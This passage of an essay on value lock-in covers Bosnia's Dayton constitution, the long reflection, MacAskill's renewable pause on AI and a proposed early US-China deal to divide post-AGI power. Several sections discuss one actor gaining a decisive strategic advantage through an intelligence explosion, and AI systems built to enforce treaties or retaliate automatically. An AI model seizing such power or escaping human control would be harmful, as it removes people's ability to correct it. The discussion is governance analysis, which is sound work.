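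Bosnia also had foreign troops and an international administrator with sweeping powers, and both were still there when the court ruled in 2009. The peace may owe more to them than to the vetoes, or it may have needed all three.

### The settlement and the four conditions

When the war stopped, Bosnia easily met the first of the four conditions for accepting a bad lock-in. Even a 10% chance of a second war as deadly as the first would have meant more than 10,000 expected deaths. Judge Ljiljana Mijović, who dissented from part of the ruling, noted that almost 1.3 million people, or 28% of the pre-war population, had become refugees abroad. Barring some citizens from two institutions is a serious wrong, but it isn't comparable to death and displacement on that scale. The case for the exclusion has since weakened, because it continues while the danger it was meant to avert has probably shrunk.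 The United Nations committee on racial discrimination made much the same argument in 2006, accepting that the arrangement might at first have been necessary for peace but objecting to keeping ethnic privileges after the emergency had eased.

On the second condition, the war has not resumed, though the foreign presence makes it impossible to tell how much the constitution contributed. The fourth condition is more worrying, because the settlement may have helped to keep the conflict alive. The Venice Commission observed that when each people elects its own member of the presidency, voters have reason to choose the fiercest defender of their own side rather than the person who would best serve the whole country. So far the harm has been limited to bad government and occasional crises.

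This lock-in has lasted only decades, and under the strict definition it may not be a lock-in at all, since the long-run future of Bosnian politics is still quite uncertain. Parliament could abolish the ethnic seats next year if the three sides agreed. Accepting the settlement in 1995 risked some decades of unfair elections, with a fair chance of repair afterwards. That is a much smaller loss than permanently losing a good future, so Dayton's success in keeping the peace is weak support for accepting anything permanent. Its failures are more instructive. If a temporary emergency measure can persist for thirty years in a small country that depends on foreign help and wants to join the European Union, a stronger regime should find it much easier to keep one.

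### Whether an expiry date would have worked

The settlement looks weakest on the third condition, that nothing less permanent would do as well. Its drafters set no time limit on the ethnic seats or the vetoes, though they wrote time limits into other clauses. For the first six years, the central bank could not create money to extend credit, and after five years parliament could change how the Constitutional Court's three foreign judges were chosen.

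A fixed end to the vetoes might well have wrecked the negotiations. Croats and Serbs feared that a majority would outvote them in the new state, and a veto that lapsed after ten years would have left them unprotected after that. They might have refused to sign, or signed and then spent the ten years preparing to secede. They would also have foreseen in 1995 that they would have to persuade everyone else to renew the vetoes, whereas under the present rules anyone who wants to abolish a veto has to persuade the people who hold it.

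The settlement could more plausibly have set an expiry date for the exclusion of Others. Ending the exclusion in the House of Peoples would have left each of the three peoples its veto, so they had less reason to fear that date. In 2005 the Venice Commission considered abolishing the vital interest veto unrealistic, but proposed confining it mainly to matters such as language, education and culture. The settlement could have provided from the start for the vetoes to be narrowed in this way.

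The mediators tried another way to make the arrangement temporary. They inserted a clause giving the European Convention on Human Rights priority over "all other law", hoping it would help phase out the discriminatory rules. Parliament may not remove this clause, so on paper it is more secure than the vetoes. But judges had to apply it, and Bosnia's Constitutional Court twice held in 2006 that the convention did not override the constitution. Later that year the court considered Pilav's complaint on its merits and ruled that the restrictions were justified "at this moment". Judge Feldman, a member of the court, called the justification temporary but thought the time for change had not yet come. A cautious judge will tend to wait, because a court that ends such rules too early may share the blame for a war, while ending them too late harms a few excluded citizens.

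### Why the vetoes outlived the war

A veto is valuable even to a politician who no longer fears a war. The Venice Commission noted that it strengthens the delegation least willing to compromise, since the others have to make concessions to get its consent. The politicians who hold the vetoes benefit directly, while the harm from parliament failing to pass laws is spread across millions of people. Each side also has reason to wait for the others to give up their vetoes first.

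The politicians who would have to approve a reform won office under the present rules, which reward parties that appeal to a single ethnic group. The success of these parties then becomes an argument for keeping the rules. Bosnia's government made this argument in *Sejdić and Finci*, citing the prominence of single-ethnicity parties as evidence that the country was not ready for simple majority rule.

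The fear behind the vetoes is sometimes real. Mijović wrote that most voters in 2006 still preferred nationalist parties because they felt safer under leaders of their own people. She also pointed to segregated schools and divided cities as signs that the conflict had not healed. Bonello doubted that judges in Strasbourg could tell when old hatreds had died down. This was his best argument, because no outsider can be sure that a peace would survive without its safeguards. But the politicians who hold the vetoes are no better placed to decide, since they have an interest in the answer. They can credit the vetoes when the country is calm and say the vetoes are needed more than ever when tension rises.

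## The long reflection and a renewable pause on AI

Bosnia's negotiators locked in rules to stop a war, while some writers on the long-term future want to lock in a few rules to prevent anyone from locking in everything else. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill uses the term "lock-in paradox" for the idea that people may have to lock in certain institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

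MacAskill thinks this may be necessary because, if nobody intervenes, cultures will compete, and the ideologies that bring the most military power and try to eliminate their rivals could suppress all the others. The rules he favours would protect free speech, let people move fairly freely between societies, and stop any one country from dominating the rest, perhaps even by limiting its population. He also hopes that a believable guarantee against lock-in would make a race less intense. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser, 2023) quotes him arguing that it would relieve rivals of the pressure to win by neglecting safety or using force.

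### Rules for keeping the future open

Besides the rule against banning criticism, Formation Research suggests that permanent rules to prevent human extinction and preserve competition might be worthwhile. The rule about criticism has the strongest case, because people need criticism to discover that any other rule was a mistake. It wouldn't be enough by itself, since a regime could let its critics talk and ignore them, or ban criticism by calling it something else, such as spreading falsehoods.

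Competition is a more doubtful candidate. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson distinguishes two ways in which values could stop changing. One power might take over the world and impose its values, or many competitors might evolve until the values that best help them survive and spread have crowded out the rest. Permanent competition makes a takeover less likely, but it also allows unlimited time for the second process to finish.

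These rules also favour some ways of life over others. In his review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein points out that openness and flexibility are themselves values, often controversial ones, and that future generations may regret them. He still thinks openness is the most prudent way to respect those generations' autonomy. Schliesser objects more strongly, arguing that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. He also argues that promoting "morally exploratory" values is different from tolerating people who are closed-minded and averse to moral risk.

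A religious community that wants its grandchildren to share its beliefs loses something under a permanent rule of openness, but it can still live as it likes and try to persuade others. It would lose far more if a rival creed locked in its own beliefs. Openness is therefore easier to justify than most lock-ins, though it isn't neutral. Reversible experiments avoid some of this difficulty. A Happier World, which made a video series about the book, proposes self-governing cities where Marxists, environmentalists or anarchists could try out their ideas, much as China tried out liberal economic policies in Shenzhen from 1979.

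Germany's constitution already protects openness by putting some principles beyond amendment. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, which West Germany adopted in 1949, forbids parliament to amend them by any majority. They include human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states that take part in making federal law. The drafters remembered March 1933, when the Reichstag, with its Communist members in prison or in hiding, gave Hitler's government the power to legislate alone. The vote met the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional change.

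The German clause is narrow, and parliament has amended other parts of the Basic Law more than sixty times. The clause can also end, because under Article 146 the Basic Law lapses when a constitution that the German people have freely adopted takes effect. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that only the people, not parliament, could merge Germany into a European federal state. The clause therefore stops politicians from using democratic procedure to abolish democracy, but leaves the people free to adopt a new constitution.

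A government that ignored the courts could break the clause. An AGI that enforced the constitution would remove this weakness, but the exit would then depend on the AGI. Its makers would have to define in advance what counts as a free decision by the people, and a mistake in that definition could close the exit for good.

### Ten thousand years of debate

The long reflection is a much larger proposal for keeping the future open. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divides history from 1945 onwards into three stages. Humanity is now in the first, the Precipice, in which it has the means to destroy itself. If it survives and reduces existential risk to a very low level, it enters the long reflection and works out what is valuable. It starts to fulfil its potential only in the third stage, after the reflection.

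MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating the meaning of life for 10,000 years, with far more knowledge and better technology than people have now. During that time, they would not settle other stars or commit civilisation to any one direction. The EA Forum entry *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years MacAskill mentioned in 2018.

MacAskill considers 10,000 years of reflection a trivial loss because humanity may survive for billions. If the future lasts a billion years, is worth 100 in total and is equally valuable throughout, losing the first 10,000 years reduces the total by only 0.001. A 1% chance that the reflection never ends and becomes a stagnant order worth 20 reduces the expected total by 0.8, which is 800 times as much. So the length of the reflection matters much less than how humanity would enter it and whether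 it could leave.

Reaching the long reflection may require some of the decisions that people are supposed to reflect on, so humanity could make its worst mistake before the reflection begins. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, gives the example of nuclear war. Removing that danger might take a global government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and either would be a momentous choice about how humanity should live. MacAskill also expects that the people reflecting may have enhanced their intelligence, although whether to alter human nature is one of the main questions they would need to settle.

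During a long reflection, humanity would have to hold off major social change. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, and they doubt that a long reflection is compatible with either. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. Growth on that scale transforms society, so people could not spend two centuries preparing for the transformation unless they stopped the growth. A reflection that let markets and elections continue would avoid this problem, but Goldstein and Salib think liberal societies have already been reflecting in that way for centuries, and they ask what the proposal would add.

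A static society might also reason badly. In 2022 Larks, a writer on the EA Forum, argued in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* that people suffer for misunderstanding the world when they engage in war, commerce and engineering. Without those pressures, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe or helped a group to demand resources. Economic stagnation would make this worse, since one person could gain only if another lost, and people would use moral arguments to compete. Larks's example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, which shut out most of the world and made no great intellectual advance that Larks knows of.

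This argument is plausible, but war has also favored many false and cruel beliefs, and one isolated country is weak evidence of how ten billion well-informed people would think. A commenter under the post raised a less familiar concern. People often become dedicated altruists because the world seems to be in a desperate state, so a generation that grew up in safety might form different values. The commenter thought this neither good nor bad in itself, but it means the setting of the reflection would influence its conclusions.

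Stocker considers the possibility that a powerful enough AI could complete the long reflection in days, which would leave rivals little time to stop cooperating. But he replies that humanity would still have to get through the period of building that AI. Goldstein and Salib add that the AI's conclusions might be very different from what people believe. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal, but if the AI could only argue its case in public, like anyone else, it might fail to persuade them, and their original disagreements would remain.

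### Who would guard the reflection

A long reflection would require restraining anyone who didn't want to wait. Stocker points out that the first group to explore the galaxy might gain enormously, so each group has reason to go before the others do. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent this.

Hanson objects to MacAskill's rules because a central power strong enough to promote a long reflection, or to stop countries from outgrowing one another, would also be strong enough to fix everyone's values. He says MacAskill worries about a tyrant using AGI to take over the world but overlooks the same danger in his own proposals. Competition may make values converge in the long run, but Hanson expects a regulator would do so much faster. He suspects that many supporters of regulation would welcome this because they think they already know the best values, though he says MacAskill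 is less confident.

*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* excerpts an earlier critique in which Hanson explained why the guardian would need so much power. Many small choices by different people tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. No government decided all at once to rebuild cities around the car, for example, and hardly any could now undo the result. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require much more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a broad consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

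The best reply comes from a commenter on that discussion, who would allow many changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. A guardian that forbade so little could leave most of life alone. It might forbid sending self-replicating probes to other stars, since nobody could call them back once they had a long enough start, while permitting new cities, new religions and ordinary economic growth. Another participant answered that reversibility always depends on how much effort and resources people will commit, and that no choice short of extinction is clearly irreversible if they commit enough. The probes are a counterexample, but many cases would be borderline, and a guardian that decided them could gradually forbid more.

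Some defenders accept that the reflection might never end and still prefer it to the alternatives. One commenter found Hanson's picture of a permanent reflection worrying, but thought it better than AGI destroying humanity or a future of astronomical suffering. A permanent reflection would then be a bad lock-in that blocks something worse, so the earlier test applies. Using the same values as before (100 for a good future, 20 for a stagnant one and −500 for the worse outcome), an open future with a 5% chance of the worse outcome is worth 70. A reflection that reliably blocked the worse outcome would be worth 92 if it had a 10% chance of never ending, and 76 if it had a 30% chance.

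The reflection's expected value falls quickly if its guardian might become a tyrant. Suppose a reflection with a 10% chance of never ending could also produce an outcome worth −500, because a dictator captures the institution that protects it. Each percentage point of that risk lowers the reflection's value by 6, so the open future becomes the better choice once the risk exceeds about 3.7%. Hanson stresses the risk of a world that stands still, but on these assumptions the risk of a tyrannical guardian matters much more. He would also choose different figures, because he sees much to value in a future of competing brain emulations, which several people in the discussion regarded as a dystopia.

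The likelihood of such a guardian depends on institutions. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), an earlier post in Schliesser's series, criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in while ignoring the institutions that prevent empire and sustain diversity. Goldstein and Salib make a similar criticism of *AGI and Lock-in*, which assumes a dominant institution with uncontested economic and military power. They note that no such institution has ever existed, and they see regular elections, separated powers and individual rights as ways of preventing one. Their argument is reassuring about countries that keep these institutions, but less so for supporters of a long reflection, who might have to create a dominant institution to protect it.

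### Starting with one month

MacAskill has since suggested a more modest route in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, a short post that he warns is less polished than his usual work. People would begin with a brief pause, and those who had lived through it would decide whether to extend it. He uses "viatopia" to mean a society on track to reach one of the best possible futures, whatever that turns out to be.

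MacAskill's main example begins when AI starts to improve itself very quickly. The leading country stops developing its most advanced AI for one month. During that month, its leaders study what is happening and take advice from AI systems much better than today's. They may decide they need a second month, and then may see good reasons to wait several more. Nobody has to agree at the start to a pause lasting decades, which MacAskill thinks is much less feasible. People also make each later decision knowing more than anyone could have known at the start.

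His second example is a constitution. Once AI has reached human level and does what people intend, the leading country invites representatives from every country to a convention, where they have one month to write rules on matters such as the ownership of space and the rights of AI systems. If a month is too short, they can adopt a temporary one-year constitution and then negotiate again. The process might finish within months, or take thousands of years if people insisted on thinking everything through for themselves.

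Reflection could become deeper as well as longer. A leader who thinks seriously about the future for a week may discover how much he has overlooked and want to think for a year. MacAskill doubts that society is wise enough today to pause for as long as it should, but it may be wise enough to pause briefly and then recognise the need for more time. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, however, argues that humans are not ready to build extremely powerful technologies, partly because they don't realise how bad they are at philosophy and long-term strategy. Leaders with this flaw may be the least likely to ask for a second month, even though they need it most.

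Bootstrapping at least avoids a danger that Goldstein and Salib see in aiming for viatopia. Under MacAskill's formal definition, a viatopia must have at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group of well-meaning people who could seize power, with a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the maximum and otherwise nothing. The seizure would achieve 10% on average, while keeping markets and democracy would achieve 45% for certain, but only the seizure could reach 50%. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which option a believer in viatopia should choose. A month's pause by an existing government doesn't require anyone to take that gamble.

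A country can pause alone only while it has a lead. If it is six months ahead, it can pause for one month and perhaps three, but after six its rivals will have caught up unless they have paused too. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would prefer that both slow down but is tempted to speed up secretly while the other waits. Laws against improving AI software would be especially hard to enforce.

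The same essay gives some reasons for hope. Political leaders have good reason to fear an economy that doubles every six months, since they are already at the top and could lose everything. Spying would probably expose a country that broke an agreement, so its rivals could respond in the next round. Repeated dealings of this kind make cooperation easier. The essay also suggests widening the leading country's advantage in advance through heavy investment, better security and controls on chip exports. But a larger lead could make that country extremely powerful, so gaining time this way adds to the danger Hanson describes.

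### Renewal by rulers and renewal by reflection

Rulers can also extend their power by repeated renewal. MacAskill introduces lock-in escape velocity with the example of a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and then those 20 to secure 40. They might at first protect only their own positions and later entrench particular laws or values. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent.

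The government escapes if each term makes the next one so much safer that its chance of lasting forever stays above zero. Suppose it has a 90% chance of surviving each term. Its chance of surviving seven terms of doubling length, which add up to 1,270 years, is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If the danger stays at 10% in every term, the government is certain to fall eventually. But if it halves the danger each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of surviving every term is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × ..., or about 81%.

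This calculation doesn't depend on the rulers' motives, so it would apply equally to a pause on AI, or to a temporary constitution, if each renewal made the next more likely. One commenter under MacAskill's post made this objection to the constitutional convention. Conventions that bind the world for a month, then a year and then longer could be an example of gradual lock-in, even if everyone involved is deliberating sincerely.

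The same commenter questioned the comparison between a ruler extending his power and people extending a pause. The ruler wants the same thing throughout, and each term gives him more means to get it. In a pause, the participants' aims may change as they reflect, so it is less clear why one extension should lead to another. MacAskill's argument needs the further assumption that more reflection is the right choice and that a little of it helps people see this. If people learn instead that the danger was small, they should end the pause after the first month.

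That possibility suggests a way to tell the two kinds of renewal apart. If people renew a pause because of what they have learned, some evidence would have persuaded them to end it, whereas rulers who want to stay in power will renew their rule whatever the evidence. An observer could ask the organisers of a pause to state at the start which results would end it, such as the most advanced systems passing a set of safety tests. If the systems passed and the organisers then invented new tests, outsiders would have reason to suspect them. This check is imperfect, because people can learn of new dangers that nobody could have listed at the start.

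It also matters who gains from an extension. A company with the best AI system on the market would benefit from a ban on building better ones, and so would officials whose jobs exist only because of the pause. They might sincerely believe the pause should continue. Bosnia's politicians have shown how easily people can mistake an arrangement that suits them for one that keeps the peace.

Another commenter thought MacAskill's plan might struggle to win support. People who want faster technological progress may see a one-month pause as a slippery slope, especially when its advocates say openly that it could become much longer. The commenter did not recommend hiding that possibility, which would be dishonest. A fixed limit on the total length would address the suspicion better, but it would give up part of what MacAskill wants, a process that lasts as long as it needs to.

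### Expiry dates, renewal votes and the power to enforce

Expiry dates are an old remedy for entrenchment. Forethought recalls that Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living. Madison replied that a government with a fixed end would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions, and risk leaving the country with no government at all if people failed to renew it in time. His last objection is serious for a pause on AI, because a safeguard that lapsed when negotiators missed a deadline by a week might be impossible to restore.

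Forethought's example of success is Intelsat, a multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements. After five years they started to negotiate permanent ones, which came into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The interim terms also stayed in force while the members negotiated the permanent ones, which avoided the problem Madison worried about.

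Expiry dates set by the calendar may work badly if AI speeds up change, since twenty years could contain as much change as several past centuries. Forethought suggests that a law might instead expire after a certain amount of computation. Whoever owned most of the computers could then influence the date by running them faster or slower, so the measurement would need independent supervision.

The voting rule for a pause can matter more than its expiry date. Suppose a council of 100 members governs the pause. If renewing it takes a two-thirds vote, any 34 members can end it. If it instead continues until two-thirds vote to stop it, any 34 can keep it going forever, the permanent veto Hanson feared. Lapsing by default protects against stagnation, but it lets a minority eager to race ahead remove a safeguard for everyone. The choice depends on which mistake would be harder to correct. Ending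 a pause too early could be fatal, while extending it by six months seldom would be, so letting a simple majority renew it seems reasonable for the first few renewals.

Later renewals could require larger majorities. A council might need 51 votes for the first extension, 60 for the third and 67 for any extension after that. This could help because an arrangement can become permanent when each term makes the next one easier to secure, and a rising threshold makes later terms harder to secure. It wouldn't help if supporters of the pause could also choose the council's members, so countries and groups outside the leading coalition would need seats that the coalition could not take away.

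Enforcement is the hardest part of the design. Intelsat ran satellites and had no army, so its members had little to fear from it when the interim agreements ended. An organisation that enforced a pause on AI would need to know where the powerful chips were and be able to stop people from using them. If it also controlled the most capable AI systems, it might be stronger than all its members combined by the time its mandate expired. Forethought warns that a project which controls superintelligence could turn into something like a world government, and that it would then be up to the project whether to return any power to outsiders.

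A promise to give up such power is worth little if nobody else can enforce it. Forethought's most promising plans for a single leader therefore divide power from the start, among several companies within one country, among a coalition of democracies, or across the whole world. A pause could also divide power. Inspectors could be allowed to count chips but not to train AI systems on them, while the chips and the most advanced systems stayed in several countries. Such an enforcer would be slower and easier to defy than a single strong authority, and one determined country might break the pause. But if the enforcer tried to stay on after its mandate ended, its members would still have the means to refuse.

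## An early deal between the United States and China to divide future power

A pause on AI provides time but leaves open who will hold power once development resumes. The United States and China could settle that in advance by agreeing how to divide the wealth and power that advanced AI will create, including the resources of space. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, March 2026) examines this idea and defends some early deals against the usual advice to wait.

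An early deal between the United States and China looks like a bad lock-in. Two governments would divide control over most of the future before anyone had reflected seriously on what to do with it. The roughly four-fifths of the world's people who live in neither country would have no say. The deal would also favour the two states that happened to lead in AI during the 2020s.

The deal would prevent a future in which one country takes nearly everything. During an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI, and progress could become so fast that a small lead grew into a decisive strategic advantage, enough for one actor to dominate all others. The winner could impose its values on the whole world, and people who disliked them would have nowhere to go. If the winner were an autocrat, those values might be one person's.

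### Half for certain or a gamble on everything

Forethought illustrates the deal with invented numbers, in which each country starts with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or with 1, while a deal guarantees each 5,000. The gamble yields 5,000.5 units on average, almost the same as the deal, but the deal is worth much more to a country if an extra unit matters less to it the more it already has.

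Forethought represents this with logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same utility, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. With base-10 logarithms, a country with 1 unit has a utility of 0 and a country with 10,000 has a utility of 4. The gamble's expected utility is therefore 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. A guaranteed 100 units also has a utility of 2, because 10² = 100. So each country should accept any guarantee above 100 units, and the deal offers 5,000.

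An even split can appeal to both sides even when the odds are uneven. Each country's expected utility from racing is 4 times its chance of winning, while half the resources has a utility of log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.7. Each country therefore accepts an even split if its chance of winning is no more than about 92%. Both accept if the United States' chance is between about 8% and 92%. Outside this range, the favourite would want more than half.

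These results depend heavily on how much the two countries dislike risk. If utility rose with the square root of resources instead, the gamble would be worth about 2,550 guaranteed units, and both sides would accept an even split only when p was between about 30% and 70%. A country that valued every unit equally would very slightly prefer the gamble. Ideologues who want to remake as much of the universe as possible might value resources this way, and they would be the hardest to bargain with.

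The example also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. Suppose each thinks it has a 95% chance of winning. Each would then demand at least 10^3.8, or about 6,300 units, and together they would demand more than there is to share. American officials already show some confidence of this kind. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips. A government that believes this, and expects chips to decide the contest, has little reason to accept an even split.

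### Why the deal has to come early

A deal between the United States and China to divide future power depends on neither country knowing which of them would come out ahead without it. Insurance works the same way. Two homeowners may agree before a storm to share the cost of lightning damage, but once lightning has struck only one house, the other owner has no reason to help pay. The forest's owner in the earlier example could only benefit from learning more, because he decided alone, but when two rivals have to agree, learning more can remove one side's reason to sign.

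Forethought measures the loss by the surplus, which is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets the smallest share it would accept rather than race.

| Chance that the United States wins | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

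If the United States and China were equally likely to win, they could agree on any split from 1% to 99%. If the United States had a 99% chance of winning, it would insist on at least 91% of everything. Some deal remains possible until the outcome is certain, but as one side becomes more likely to win, the terms for the other come closer to surrender.

Forethought argues that delaying a deal shrinks the surplus on average, even though a country that is behind might hope to get better terms if its luck changes. Today's estimate of the odds must equal the average of the estimates that both sides expect to hold later, because if they expected the figure to rise, they would raise it now. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance, and within a year this will become either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus today is about 8,400 units. It would rise to about 9,400 at 70% but fall to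 about 6,000 at 90%, an average of 7,700.

The leader might still prefer to wait because its bargaining position could improve, but the other side can offer it a large enough share to settle now. If the two countries waited a year and then split the surplus equally, they would end up with either about 5,300 units for the United States and 4,700 for China, or about 7,000 and 3,000. Under logarithmic utility, those prospects are worth about 6,090 guaranteed units to the United States and 3,760 to China, or 9,850 in total. Both would therefore do better by dividing all 10,000 units today, with 6,150 for the United States and 3,850 for China. This works only if they have the same information. A country that secretly knew of a breakthrough would rather wait, and its rival might see an eager offer as a sign of weakness.

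Individuals could also make deals that depend on uncertainty. In an example from Forethought, Bob will have 100 units if the world is rich after AGI and 10 if it is poor. Annie has the same prospects but doesn't mind risk. Bob promises her 30 units if the world is rich, and she promises him 8 if it is poor. Bob will then have either 70 or 18, which he prefers, and Annie's average rises from 55 to 66.

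People could also make deals that depend on the answers to moral questions. Ava might value resources far more if there are objective moral facts, while Ben values them equally either way. He could agree to pay her if there are such facts, and she could agree to pay him if there aren't, with an AI system they both trust as the judge. Common-law courts generally won't enforce a promise of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, which would rule out some of these deals. Enforcement is harder still for states, because they have no authority above them to enforce their agreements.

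### How the two sides could enforce it

States keep treaties partly because breaking them damages their reputation and invites sanctions. Neither would deter a state that could dominate everyone else by breaking its word. States have broken promises for much smaller gains. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain, and twenty years later Russia seized Crimea. Forethought considers several ways to make a power-sharing deal hold, and is unsure whether they would work but more hopeful than not.

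The two countries could agree to grow at the same pace, with each ready to retaliate if the other gets ahead. Cooperation can last if each can observe the other's strength, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The Soviet Union and the United States used satellites and inspectors to verify their arms treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that each side stayed vulnerable and had less to gain from defecting. Rivals in AI might likewise stay able to disable each other's systems, an idea Hendrycks and colleagues developed in 2025 as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

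Balanced growth fails if one side can build a decisive capability in secret. Satellite photographs can reveal missile silos but not a better way of training AI. If a country that ignored the limits could double its capabilities in three months, and its rival took three months to notice, the rival would by then be far behind. New technology could also upset the balance without any cheating. A guest on a Forethought podcast discussed whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence, and expected the United States to build that capability but not use it. China might not want to rely on such restraint, especially since the United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002.

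The two sides could negotiate in stages, as countries did with *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959). Seven of the twelve signatories claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. Article IV did not require any country to give up its claim or recognise another's, but it barred new claims while the treaty was in force. The signatories left minerals for later. In 1988 the parties adopted a separate mining treaty, the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, which had to be consistent with Article IV. It never came into force, and in 1991 they agreed to ban mining instead.

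This arrangement has lasted more than sixty years with very little administration. Observers may inspect any station at any time, but *Antarctic Treaty*, a guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that no administrative body oversees the treaty's implementation. However, no country could have used Antarctica to dominate the others, so none had much to gain by cheating or by racing to grow stronger before the next round of talks. Staging therefore suits distant star systems better than chips and data centres, because star systems bring no military advantage for a long time.

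A threat to retaliate can be hard to believe, because carrying it out after it has failed to deter may only make matters worse. Forethought suggests that each country could hand the decision to AI systems built to retaliate anyway. The Soviet Union had a crude version called Dead Hand, meant to ensure a nuclear response even if an attack killed the country's leaders. An AI system could fit its response to the size of the violation of the deal. A country could also install a system that would damage the country itself for breaking the deal.

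Each side would need to verify that the other's system would act as promised, which may be no easier than watching for violations directly. Such a system could also punish a violation that never happened. If the chance of this were one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one such mistake in a century would be almost 10%. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false, but a machine built to retaliate automatically might have treated it as real.

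The two governments have also started to move away from automatic retaliation. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, AsiaOne reported. If a human has to approve retaliation, that person can refuse, which automatic retaliation is meant to prevent. Milder automatic penalties, such as shutting down some of the violator's data centres, might still be compatible with the agreement.

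The United States and China could instead build a joint military force, run by AI systems whose task is to uphold the deal. If humans ran a force strong enough to restrain both countries, others would have a strong incentive to seize control of it. Forethought thinks an AI enforcer might avoid this problem, because the two sides would design its motives together and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to verify. As with an AGI-enforced constitution, it would be difficult to give the system the right goals. Neither country could stop an enforcer with the wrong goals, and even one with the right goals would have power over every government.

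A gentler approach would be for the United States and China to merge some functions. European Union members gradually combined their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war between them harder to imagine. Goldstein and Salib proposed in 2025 that rival powers develop the most advanced AI together.

The United States and China are still far from such a deal. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a new dialogue in which they plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

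### What the rest of the world would gain

In Forethought's example, the deal greatly benefits both countries but gains the world almost nothing. With the deal, they hold 10,000 units in total. Without it, the winner and loser together hold 10,001. Each country benefits because the deal insures it against losing. An impartial observer has no reason to value that insurance if they think that both countries would use resources equally well and that twice the resources would do twice as much good.

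Forethought gives other reasons for an impartial observer to favour the deal. Having two systems would let people compare them, and perhaps leave one for the other. Someone who doesn't know which moral view is right may also prefer a future that contains several, because if both sides survive, they can trade. Dividing the resources wouldn't justify this preference alone, since half the resources for the right view is worth the same on average as an even chance of all of them.

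In moral trade, people with different values make an exchange that each thinks improves the world. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a society in which most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a smaller gain from a trade between animal welfarists, who want fewer wild animals to suffer, and deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature. If they fight for control with even odds, each side can expect 50% of what it wants. If the welfarists instead remove only the suffering animals that the ecologists care about least, each side might be guaranteed 60%.

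Two superpowers may have values that leave little room for trade. If each wants to fill the universe with its own kind of society, and values each additional galaxy as much as the last, every galaxy one gains is a loss to the other. Similar values can make trade even harder. For example, two groups that both care most about worship but pray to different gods have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

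Forethought argues that early deals benefit everyone who makes them and hurt nobody else. The rest of the world is unharmed only if a single winner would otherwise have taken everything. If many countries would otherwise have kept some power, the deal hurts them. Spain and Portugal made a similar deal in 1494, drawing a line through the Atlantic to divide the lands that Europeans were discovering. They knew little about what lay on either side. The people living in those lands had no say, and England, France and the Netherlands later ignored the line.

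The United States and China could give other countries a share and still both benefit from a deal. At even odds, each needs only slightly more than 100 of the 10,000 units to prefer a deal, so they could give away almost 9,800. If one side had a 90% chance of winning, they could give away only about 6,000. An early deal would therefore let them give away much more than a late one, but it wouldn't give either country a motive to do so. Other countries would need some leverage of their own. The Netherlands has a little, for example, because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

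### Deciding before people are wise enough

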